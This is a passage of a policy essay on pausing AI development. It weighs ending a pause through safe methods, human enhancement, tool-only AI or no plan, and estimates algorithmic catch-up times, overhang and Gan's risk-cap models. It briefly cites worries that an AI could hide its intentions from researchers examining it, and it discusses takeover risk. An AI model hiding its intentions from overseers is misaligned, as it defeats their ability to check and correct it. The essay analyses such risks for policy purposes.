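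People must also be able to recognise a safe method. A commenter in the discussion *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* thinks a lot depends on whether institutions can check the quality of safety research, and expects this to be feasible but by no means certain. The commenter adds that if institutions couldn't check even human researchers' work given substantial time, a substantial pause wouldn't solve the problem either. A government might then be willing to pay for a safe method but unable to tell one that works from one that only appears to.

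### When a lower cost can replace coordination

Once a safe method exists, reducing the burden it places on developers can substitute for making them more willing to accept that burden, and vice versa. Suppose that a safe method would delay a new system by 24 months, but developers will accept a delay of only 18 under their current agreement. The method becomes acceptable to them whether researchers cut six months from the delay or governments strengthen the agreement until developers accept six months more.

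Coordination and safe methods are substitutes, as some people regard them, if either can close the six-month gap between the delay a safe method requires and the delay developers will accept. Once researchers have cut six months from the method, or governments have got developers to accept six more, the other contributes nothing. But if each can manage only three months, the method is adopted only if both succeed. The two are then complements, even though a month cut from the required delay still closes the gap as much as a month added to what developers will accept. So the further a method's delay exceeds what developers will accept, the more likely it is that both kinds of work are necessary.

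If developers become willing to wait another year, this can make up for a safe method that takes a year longer, but not for the lack of any safe method. And developers who won't make any sacrifice won't use a method that requires one. At least some progress on safe methods and some coordination are therefore necessary, and beyond that minimum, more of one can make up for less of the other.

How much a pause and safe methods need each other depends on how much delay people will accept for safety. In a forum discussion about getting AI systems to do alignment research, one commenter guessed that this approach might cause a two-year delay in a typical case, and perhaps a considerably longer one. The commenter put the chance that people would accept burdens equivalent to two years of delay to avoid an existential catastrophe at about 50%, and compared this to Google accepting substantial drawbacks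 for security, such as running 10% slower. But Google gets much of the benefit of its own security, whereas a developer that avoids a global catastrophe bears the whole delay and shares the benefit with everybody, including the rivals that overtake it.

If the guess is right, there is an even chance that people would accept a two-year delay to use a safe method. Suppose researchers have a 40% chance of finding such a method in time. If the two chances are independent, the chance that researchers find the method and people accept the delay is 20%. Increasing either chance by half, to 60% for finding the method or 75% for accepting the delay, would raise the combined chance to 30%.

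Another participant in the discussion thought that whether the plan would work in theory was a less interesting question than whether anyone would carry it out. If OpenAI could use its AI systems to solve alignment in two years, but could use the same systems to build a misaligned superintelligence in a year and a half, the solution would help only if the company held back for the remaining six months. Similarly, knowing that a two-year American moratorium would be long enough wouldn't help if the government never imposed one.

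In his median scenario among those that go badly, Christiano expected concern about the risk to delay AI development by one to two years. If the risks looked significant but were fairly subtle, he expected a delay of only three to six months. A safe method that adds two years to development would barely fit within the first range and would take at least 18 months too long for the second. So people may be least willing to accept delays for safety when the danger is hard to see, and researchers who find convincing evidence of the danger could do as much to get a slow method adopted as those who make the method faster.

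## Proposals to end a pause another way, or never

Some of the strongest advocates of a pause don't plan to use it to look for a safe method. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, because they don't trust today's researchers to solve alignment. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for keeping the most dangerous kind of AI off limits and building tools instead. Others want governments to stop development now and decide afterwards how to use the time.

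### Making people more intelligent

A 2024 strategy update by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives uploading as an example of the enhancement Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means copying the workings of a brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did and wants the same things. Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues differ in how hopeful they are about alignment research, and MIRI continued its own research.

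Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they blame human judgement, because researchers' belief that they have a solution is today only weak evidence that they have one. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who felt that they were learning to make gold and couldn't tell that feeling from real knowledge. Scientists normally survive such mistakes and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

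Suppose that five of 100 proposed safe methods would work, and that a group of researchers approves 90% of the good proposals and, by mistake, 20% of the bad ones. On average, the group approves 4.5 good methods and 19 bad ones, so an approved method has only a 19% chance of working. If the group mistakenly approved just 1% of the bad proposals, the chance would be 83%. A longer pause gives the researchers more proposals to look at, but it doesn't by itself make their approval more reliable. Yudkowsky's guess, quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, is that unenhanced researchers with a hundred years to work would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end.

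He and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Einstein found general relativity by thinking hard about a little evidence, before anybody could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. They prefer enhanced people to AIs for this research because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everybody else.

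Smarter people might also help without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page by the same authors, suggests that such people could design better treaties and institutions, and could speed up science and medicine, which would leave less reason to rush towards superhuman AI. If so, enhancement might make a pause last longer. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) makes a more general argument for human intelligence amplification (HIA). Making people less intelligent would surely not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. This is a fair reason to want enhancement, but it doesn't show that enhancement would arrive in time.

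A commenter on the strategy update disagreed that ordinary researchers must fail. The commenter thought they might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong assumption about absolute rest, and then special relativity arrived quite suddenly. On this reading, Einstein's success without enhancement is a reason to recruit more people with different assumptions. Both sides generalise from a few geniuses, and neither knows how hard alignment is compared with relativity.

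### How long enhancement would take

Carlsmith expects that enhancing biological brains would require a pause of more than a decade. Researchers would first have to make the technique work and produce the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research they were enhanced for. AI could speed up the early biology, but the later work would still depend on a small number of human brains thinking at human speed.

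The slowest ways to enhance human intelligence involve selecting embryos or editing their genes. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If developing the technique takes five years and the research takes another ten, which are both guesses, the pause has to last 35 to 40 years. Editing the genes of adult brains or using brain-computer interfaces would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but both are more speculative. Biotechnology researchers have told Yudkowsky and Soares that they see promising near-term approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares still call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, and recommend it as one of several things to try.

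Emulations would avoid some of these limits, since people could copy them and run them faster than a brain. But Carlsmith thinks a trustworthy emulation is quite far away. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large increase in effort could make a big difference, as could help from AI. Even then, he would still expect emulation to take longer than building AI systems that do alignment research, because it depends on slow biological experiments. The rules of the pause would also have to allow the AI labour and computing power that emulation requires.

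Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a large number of enhanced researchers working for years or decades, and they insist that the halt comes first. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced humans in a race with AI to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology, which would have had no chance against the Model T. The pause would therefore have to last while the enhanced researchers grew up or recovered from the procedure, and then until they solved the problem.

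Enhanced researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects that they will at some point have to do alignment research on actual AI systems. Governments will then face the same problems of leaks and approval as they would have without enhancement. Enhancement may greatly improve the chance that somebody finds a safe method and recognises it, but the pause still ends only when somebody has found one.

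One version of the plan might avoid this problem. According to MIRI, Soares has proposed that researchers give up building AGI from scratch and pursue emulation or enhancement instead. Regulators could find it hard to tell when AI is safe enough to continue, but it is much easier to tell whether an emulation or enhancement has succeeded, and the risks are far lower. Enhanced people could then provide many of the near-term benefits others hope to get from AI. Carlsmith mentions a variant in which emulations work only on raising their own intelligence while keeping their values intact. He suspects that any such route would involve something about as dangerous as aligning AI. People with greatly increased abilities might also seek power, and small differences in values could matter more once they had it.

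Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced researchers would need only a modest increase in intelligence, far short of superintelligence. They accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, and they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. These precautions may be enough for a modest increase. But if the increase has to be much larger, the world needs a safe method of raising a mind's intelligence, which looks much like the problem that enhancement was supposed to avoid.

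### Building tools instead

Aguirre has a different reason for not relying on a safe method. He doubts that people could control a superintelligence at all. He compares the person in charge to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern could not understand what the company was doing. He thinks this is close to a mathematical fact, although he hopes that AI built by totally different methods might have provable safety properties. Many other dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, including war between great powers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

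Aguirre's proposal depends on defining AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is extremely capable but only at Go. A very capable system that answers questions on any subject but takes no actions lacks autonomy. He would allow all of these, with more precautions for systems that have two of the properties, and would forbid full AGI and superintelligence.

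Since nobody can measure these properties exactly, he would also limit computing power. Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI system's output at 10²⁷ operations, which was more than anyone had used to train a system when he wrote in March 2025. They would also cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. The chips could help enforce these caps, for instance by connecting only to approved chips or by stopping unless a regulator renewed their licence. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove them at fault. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or sufficiently controllable.

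Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tools, he notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that refining language models of GPT-4's generation, without building larger ones, could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. Scientists would get powerful tools, and many fewer workers would lose their jobs to machines. But cures for diseases would take longer, which Aguirre calls "a real cost".

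Carlsmith agrees that narrower or less independent systems could provide many of the benefits, but guesses that the losses would be larger than supporters of plans like Aguirre's tend to hope. It may also be hard to keep systems within these limits. Aguirre admits in a footnote that pushing any one of the three properties very hard tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general, capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. For example, someone could write a short program that keeps asking an advice-only system what to do next and carries out the answers.

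Even the permitted tools require safety research. Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what any tool acting by itself can do, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes developers can eventually get such guarantees from mathematical proof, but this now works only for quite short programs and simple properties. His plan therefore needs safe methods from the beginning, though for systems that are probably much easier to make safe.

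Carlsmith mainly objects to treating tool AI as a permanent answer. He sees both a global pause and a focus on tool AI as temporary stages. Permanent enforcement would be hard to sustain and could itself be dangerous, and giving up the main benefits of superintelligence for ever could be a catastrophe even if nobody dies in an AI takeover. He uses a rough figure of 10% for the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, over a century without AI. If safe superintelligence could remove much of that risk, a permanent ban would leave people exposed to it every century. Ordinary researchers, AI systems safe enough to help them, or enhanced humans could bring about the next stage.

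Aguirre leaves room for the ban to end. He writes of choosing not to replace humanity with machines "at least for a while", and would let people go further if they had strong safety guarantees and had first held a meaningful global dialogue. He argues that people can wait and still enjoy the benefits later, but may lose everything if they rush. The benefits will be available later only if someone eventually finds a safe method. If no one does, waiting means giving them up for good, and the danger is the only remaining reason for the ban.

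Other supporters of a long halt also hope to end it. MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build one at some point if people could steer it properly. They differ from people who want a safe method during the pause mostly over the deadline. Under a ban that could really last indefinitely, researchers could take fifty years or two hundred, and wait to declare success until they were sure. That would be a big advantage if Yudkowsky is right about how easily researchers fool themselves. But Aguirre himself expects limits on computing power to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

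### Stopping without a plan

Some people want to halt AI development without first settling what should come afterward. *If Anyone Builds It* offers to "shake hands" with anybody who wants to shut down frontier development, including people who dislike the idea of human enhancement, and leaves the debate over whether governments should ban or subsidise enhancement until the immediate danger has passed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also leaves open what should follow a halt, saying only that it should last long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward".

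This is a good argument for starting a pause. People will know more about AI in five years, and a decision about whether to build superintelligence should involve many people who have not yet thought about it. Demanding a complete plan also makes it easy to block a halt that most people want. Suppose 30% of voters want to use a halt to enhance people, 30% to build tools, and 30% to do safety research. Then 90% support a halt even though no plan has a majority.

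In the same example, once the halt is in force, its supporters split again into three groups of 30%, and no group can get its plan for ending the halt adopted. The only thing most of them can still agree on is continuing it, so the halt would go on until the groups compromised or enforcement failed. Unlike an extinguished fire, which stays out without further effort, a halt works only while developers keep obeying it. If they stop, the danger returns whether or not anybody has decided what to do.

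Some plans also need to start early because they take years. If a pause lasts ten years and people spend the first four discussing its purpose, any plan that needs more than six years can't be finished in time. The rules governments adopt at the start can also rule out some plans. Dismantling most large data centres might make the pause easier to enforce, but it would also remove the computing power researchers need to run emulations or study advanced AI systems. Governments could avoid the worst of these problems by immediately funding several kinds of research without choosing among them, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. This requires much less agreement than a plan for ending the pause.

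People could use a pause to improve institutions instead of doing technical research. Carlsmith takes this option seriously but sees difficulties. It is hard to say when this preparation would be finished, because there is no obvious point at which society is ready for advanced AI. Power could also become more concentrated during a pause, whereas technical knowledge seldom gets worse while people wait. He also worries that slowing down to get wiser always sounds reasonable, which makes it easy to overlook the practical downsides of delay. Better institutions might well make a better decision about when to resume, but if nobody has a safe method by then, the best they can do is extend the pause.

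### If the halt fails early

If an international halt broke down after eight years, people would immediately need a safe method, whichever of these approaches they had taken. Any children enhanced as embryos would still be at primary school, and the first emulations might be years away. If the world had concentrated on tools, it would have better medicine and perhaps more secure software, but developers would know little more about building AGI safely unless they had also studied that. People who had put off planning would have whatever they had happened to work on.

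If the halt lasted fifty years, the proposals would differ in whether they still needed a safe method. Enhanced researchers might have found one by then, so enhancement would have postponed the need for a safe method and improved the odds of meeting it. A world of tools could do without one for as long as the ban held, but permanently only if the ban were permanent. Stopping without a plan would leave both options open, and the fifty years could pass without a decision between them.

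## How long a pause can hold

Whether a halt lasts eight years or fifty depends largely on how long governments can stop people from building advanced AI in secret. Most plans try to do this by limiting computing power, because inspectors can find large data centres and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But a fixed limit weakens over time as training data and algorithms improve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a cap on computing power wouldn't pause development, because these improvements would let developers keep building better models under the cap. They would also help a secret project, or one in a country that never joined the agreement.

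### The catch-up time

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation developers need each year to train a model of the same capability. If the requirement falls to a third every year, a project that can manage only a third of the leader's computation when a pause begins can match the frozen frontier a year later. In general,

years to catch up = ln(computing gap) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

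where the computing gap is the leader's computing power divided by the project's. A project with 10% of the leader's computing power faces a gap of 10, so at a gain of 3× a year it needs 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. A project with 1% faces a gap of 100 and needs 4.2 years. At 6× a year, the times fall to about 1.3 and 2.6 years. Taking away nine-tenths of a project's chips therefore delays it only until algorithms become ten times as efficient.

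A project that also acquires chips will catch up sooner. If it doubles its computing power every year while algorithms improve threefold, the gap shrinks sixfold each year. But the frozen frontier may not be dangerous yet. If a dangerous system needs ten times as much computation as the frontier did, the project with 1% of the frontier's computation faces a 1,000-fold gap, which takes 6.3 years to close at threefold a year. That extra time is a reason to pause early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends conservative limits because nobody knows where the catastrophic thresholds are.

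### How fast algorithms improve

The 3× figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8× gain in efficiency each year. Using this estimate, Carlsmith calculates that a rogue project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

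The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time in the preprint, but a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the conference version. The project with 1% needs 13 months to catch up if computation requirements halve every 2 months, and 12 years if they halve every 22 months.

The study also covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and much of the recent improvement has come from later stages. Two studies from December 2025 used newer models and found faster progress. In the first, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), mainly at the research group Epoch AI, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation, they looked at three families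 of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same training recipe, so any difference in capability comes from extra computation. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms, and estimated that gain at about 6× a year.

The range is wide here too, from 1× to 50×. The central estimates for the three families are 4×, 5× and 20×, each based on only four models. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, they estimated about 9× a year.

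The other study, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), used a more direct method. For each level of capability, it tracked the smallest amount of computation anyone had used to reach that level, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. After considering other evidence, the author's best guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

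A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which later models could easily beat. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable, because its estimates for different capability levels ranged from about 1× to more than 19,000×. Even so, the two made similar forecasts for the following year, one of a roughly 13-fold fall and the other of a 20-fold fall, and the commenter agreed that 3× was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

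Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the output of existing models. In an early example of this training technique, called distillation, developers kept 97% of a language model's capabilities with 3% of the computation used for the original. A hidden project would have both advantages during a pause unless governments restricted access to the strongest existing models, so the higher estimates may fit it better than those for the frontier.

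Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, later reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he said it might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three separate sources for a lower figure of about 3× to 4×, though one is Amodei's guess and another is based on the falling price of using models.

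| Yearly efficiency gain | Central estimate from | Catch-up with 10% of the computing power | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's review | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 20× | MIRI | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

All these times may be too short for a small project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that the biggest algorithmic improvements help much more when developers have a lot of computing power. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress may have made algorithms only 20 times as efficient, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho et al. (2024) estimated for the whole field. A secret project with a handful of chips might therefore gain little from new algorithms. But a project with 1% of a leading company's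 computing power would still work at a vastly larger scale than 10¹⁶ operations, and the paper's estimates for such scales are extrapolated from much smaller experiments.

### How a pause would change the rate

Every estimate in the table comes from years when companies were racing. A pause would slow algorithmic progress. Carlsmith expects this if the pause greatly reduces the number of people working on AI capabilities and the computing power available for their experiments. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who can't run large ones would find it harder to tell which ideas work. If the pause halved the speed of progress, every time in the table would double.

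AI systems that do AI research could speed up algorithmic progress again. If a pause began after such systems had been built, a government could secretly use them to improve algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes controls on AI training and on the use of AI systems that can substantially automate AI development.

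It also warns that progress may come in jumps. If algorithms improved by exactly 3× every year, governments would see the agreement becoming unstable and could lower the limits in time. But if algorithms didn't improve for four years and then someone discovered a method 81 times as efficient, the average would still be 3× a year, and governments would get no warning. Gundlach's experiments suggest that past progress was uneven in this way. One change, from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer that language models now use, accounted for 72% of the measured improvement on a logarithmic scale.

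In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett draws a similar conclusion about governments that have not yet paused. The spread of chips, better algorithms and the public release of dangerous models could make a pause impossible, and governments may be unable to tell when it is too late. He recommends taking cheap steps now to preserve the option of pausing.

Governments could respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the limits on computing power. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, governments would have to cut the permitted computing power to 1/243 of its original level to keep the same capability out of reach for five years, or to 1/7,776 at 6× a year. Such limits would eventually affect ordinary businesses and researchers, and more and more people would own enough chips to break them.

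Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last several decades, partly because of algorithmic progress, but he thinks a large coalition could keep anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. Limits on computing power could tighten over time, and he thinks a determined government could enforce a ban on algorithmic research fairly well at home. Knowing what rival governments are doing is harder. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years under a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective way to check compliance. If each government expects its rivals to continue algorithmic research secretly, it has reason to do the same, even if it believes the research is dangerous.

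This secret race would limit how long the pause could last, and governments that foresaw it might defect early or never join. More thorough surveillance would help, but Carlsmith finds the amount needed frightening in itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes some proposals in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can shut it down. This would deter open defection using inspected data centres, but the other signatories would have no keys to data centres they didn't know about.

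The evidence supports the premise that a pause will end, at least if it relies on limiting computing power, but doesn't show when. A pause might last a decade if the coalition enforcing it leaves rogue projects with less than 1% of the leader's computing power and also slows research. It might last only a year or two if the coalition overlooks a project with 10%.

### A pause that nobody lifts

Matthew Barnett worries instead that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he gives a 10–50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might write an indefinite ban into law or keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did with its 2011 moratorium on nuclear power. They might also regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it in practice. He compares this to nuclear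 power in the United States, where building plants is still legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

He thinks a temporary pause would be extended by default, because nobody knows how to strictly prove that an AI system is safe. Many people worry that an AI could hide its intentions even from researchers who examine it closely. He doubts that developers could produce such a proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these systems. The 2023 open letter's requirement that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" might raise the same difficulty, depending on who decided which doubts were reasonable.

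Some workers might also want to keep the ban because they fear for their jobs, and some voters would prefer things as they are. As unused chips and ideas accumulated, ending the pause would become more frightening, because capabilities might jump almost overnight. A society that foresaw this might extend the pause again, which would make the eventual jump larger.

Barnett doesn't think such a ban could hold for more than a few decades without something like a global police state. He notes that the world can't even get rid of tax havens, and a country that built advanced AI alone would gain far more than a tax haven does. He also expects the price of training to keep falling. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently require a data centre. He estimates that about 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level system, and that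 much computation cost around $1 million when he wrote. Even if an international ban made chips about ten times as expensive, a decade of ordinary hardware progress could bring the price back down.

His two claims are consistent if the law stays in force after it stops being effective. Developers who obeyed it could not advance, while secret projects would gradually catch up and then overtake them. People who had ignored the rules would then be the first to build a dangerous system, after years in which careful developers could not compete with them.

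A safe method would help whether the pause collapses or continues indefinitely. If it collapses, developers will need the method because they will soon be building the systems anyway. If it continues, only a safe method could justify lifting it on safety grounds, since the danger would otherwise be as great after thirty years as at the start. The method would then let people have the benefits of advanced AI and give governments a reason to let careful developers go ahead before reckless ones do.

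But having a method might not be enough to end an indefinite pause. If the law requires strict proof, governments could leave a good method unused because nobody can prove that it works. People who support the ban to protect their jobs would have no reason to change their minds, since a safe AI could replace them too. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus, because delay has its own risks. People who want a permanent ban would welcome what Barnett predicts, except for the police state.

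Barnett thinks the case for an AI catastrophe was too weak to justify an indefinite pause. People who agree will see the extension as a pure loss, but those who think the danger is high may see it as protection until researchers find a safe method.

### A badly managed "unpause"

Even if governments lift a pause, they may do it badly. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company, would like the whole world to pause if everyone shared his view of the risks. His ideal pause would also cover the production of AI chips and major algorithmic advances. It would end once people knew how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and it would start again before they went beyond that point.

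Karnofsky worries that campaigners would get only a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that let companies keep building chips and improving algorithms. The pause might then end because developers had found a way to scale up that the law didn't cover, because governments had accepted safeguards that looked attractive but were insufficient, or because nothing terrible had happened and people decided that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. He thinks that progress could then be extraordinarily fast, much faster than without a pause, and the international race more intense.

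Suppose that during a three-year ban on large training runs, the stock of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. When the ban ends, a developer can use 8 times as many chips and algorithms 27 times as efficient, so its effective computing power is 216 times what it was. Without the ban, developers would have reached the same point in the same three years, but they would have built and studied several generations of models on the way. After the ban, they could use this stored-up progress, or overhang, to make the whole jump in one training run, without the chance to notice problems at the stages in between.

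Halting chip production as well, as Karnofsky would prefer, would stop the overhang from building up, but it is much harder politically. A commenter replying to him argued that a halt strict enough to last more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and cost many jobs. Another commenter thought the damage would depend on the details. Halting chip production would also help the pause last, because in Gan's model of two countries, growing stocks of chips shorten the time to respond to cheating.

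The overhang may also be less harmful than it seems. A second paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a pause in which researchers learn nothing. If computing power doesn't grow, the pause only adds risk, because people spend longer using a model that is already dangerous. If it does grow, the developer also spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels after the pause. In the paper's example, the two effects cancel out for a pause that starts in month 12.8. An earlier pause lowers the total risk, and a later one raises it.

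This result depends on the assumption that going twice as fast makes each moment of training only twice as dangerous. If the danger rises faster than that, for instance because researchers no longer have time to examine each model, rapid catch-up could make the pause harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges this, and mentions the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. The assumption is doubtful in the situation that worries Karnofsky, where developers resume in a hurry with poor safeguards.

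A more practical reply is to release the overhang slowly. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof wants slowdowns to take account of overhang and to move the world slowly through the range of capabilities where efforts to reduce risk do the most good. Suppose regulators let each training run use at most twice the effective computing power of the last, with three months between runs for safety checks. Developers in the example above would then need about two years to use up their 216-fold increase. Governments would have to enforce these steps while everyone could see how much capability the first to break the rules would gain, and the checks would have to distinguish a safe method from the superficial kind that Karnofsky fears.

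Karnofsky thinks a partial pause would probably be good if American law banned training runs larger than those behind the best existing models, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips or algorithms. The law would need broad public support and an understanding that it would last until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risks. It would also show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. But he would oppose a pause by executive order if enforcement was patchy, hardware and algorithms were unaffected, and the next administration was likely to overturn it. He has little confidence in either judgement.

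## Whether research during a pause would produce a safe method

A pause makes AI safer only if research during it produces protections that work on stronger systems. A few months may be enough if safety research is productive, but otherwise people could wait for years and be little safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan works out what a government can promise when it doesn't know whether safety research is productive.

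A government might promise to cap the risk of catastrophe, for example at 1% per company per month. It might also promise to cap the delay, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research reduces that risk.

### How much safer the last model must become

Gan models one leading lab's progress from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to the first that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research produces stronger models, which speed up the research. As in Gan's model of two countries, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge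 that makes every later model less dangerous.

The lab can learn faster by giving safety research more computing power, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers also learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising that share 20-fold, from 5% to 100%, therefore multiplies the speed of learning by only

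0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.74.

Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the scenario has a hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard is a rate, so it can be above 1, and at this rate the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 94%. The cap is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Safety research must therefore reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, which means halving it about 5.8 times. If the lab uses all its computing power for safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months.

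It has 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the cap on delay allows another 12. But if research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same halvings would take 34.4 months, and the lab would have to break one of the promises. The lowest productivity that could work is

17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

of the assumed figure. A government that can't rule out a lower productivity can't promise both caps, whatever rules it writes. Even 0.57 is optimistic, since a lab that spent all 30 months on safety would have no computing power left for developing anything.

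### Learning first and developing later

To find a policy that would work, Gan considers learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the lab stops developing stronger models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then does the development it would have done at full speed, but a year late. Because the lab's computing power has quadrupled by then, this development takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety research.

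Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe under the policy is 8% at that threshold and 2% if research is as productive as assumed. Full-speed development at the assumed productivity has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work if research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

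Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The loss is that small only because the services are worth far more in the later years. A government confident that research is at least as productive as assumed could choose a milder version, in which the lab spends 7.5 months on learning and then gives customers 39% of its computing power during the replay. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but the chance of catastrophe would rise from 2% to 8%.

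More than half of the protection comes after the halt. At the lowest productivity that works, the first 12 months halve the hazard about 2.8 times, and research during the replay halves it another four times. The total is one halving more than before because training a stronger model at the end of the replay is as dangerous as running the current one. If the lab went back to spending 5% on safety after the first 12 months, research would have to be 1.08 times as productive as assumed to keep the hazard under the cap. At the assumed productivity, this schedule would still help a lot, reducing the chance of catastrophe to 9%, but it wouldn't keep the promise. A government that wanted to keep it would need rules about safety research that outlasted the halt.

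The policy also relies on early knowledge continuing to protect later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the required productivity would increase from 0.69 to 1.07. Methods that work only on the models available during the pause would therefore be a poor basis for ending it.

### Guesses behind the figures

Gan calculated the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 from guesses. He took his inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them "for the sake of example": 18 months of development at full speed, a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and a chance of about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Although that arrangement isn't a pause, Gan assumed that it would have the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start, and worked backwards to find how productive research would have to be.

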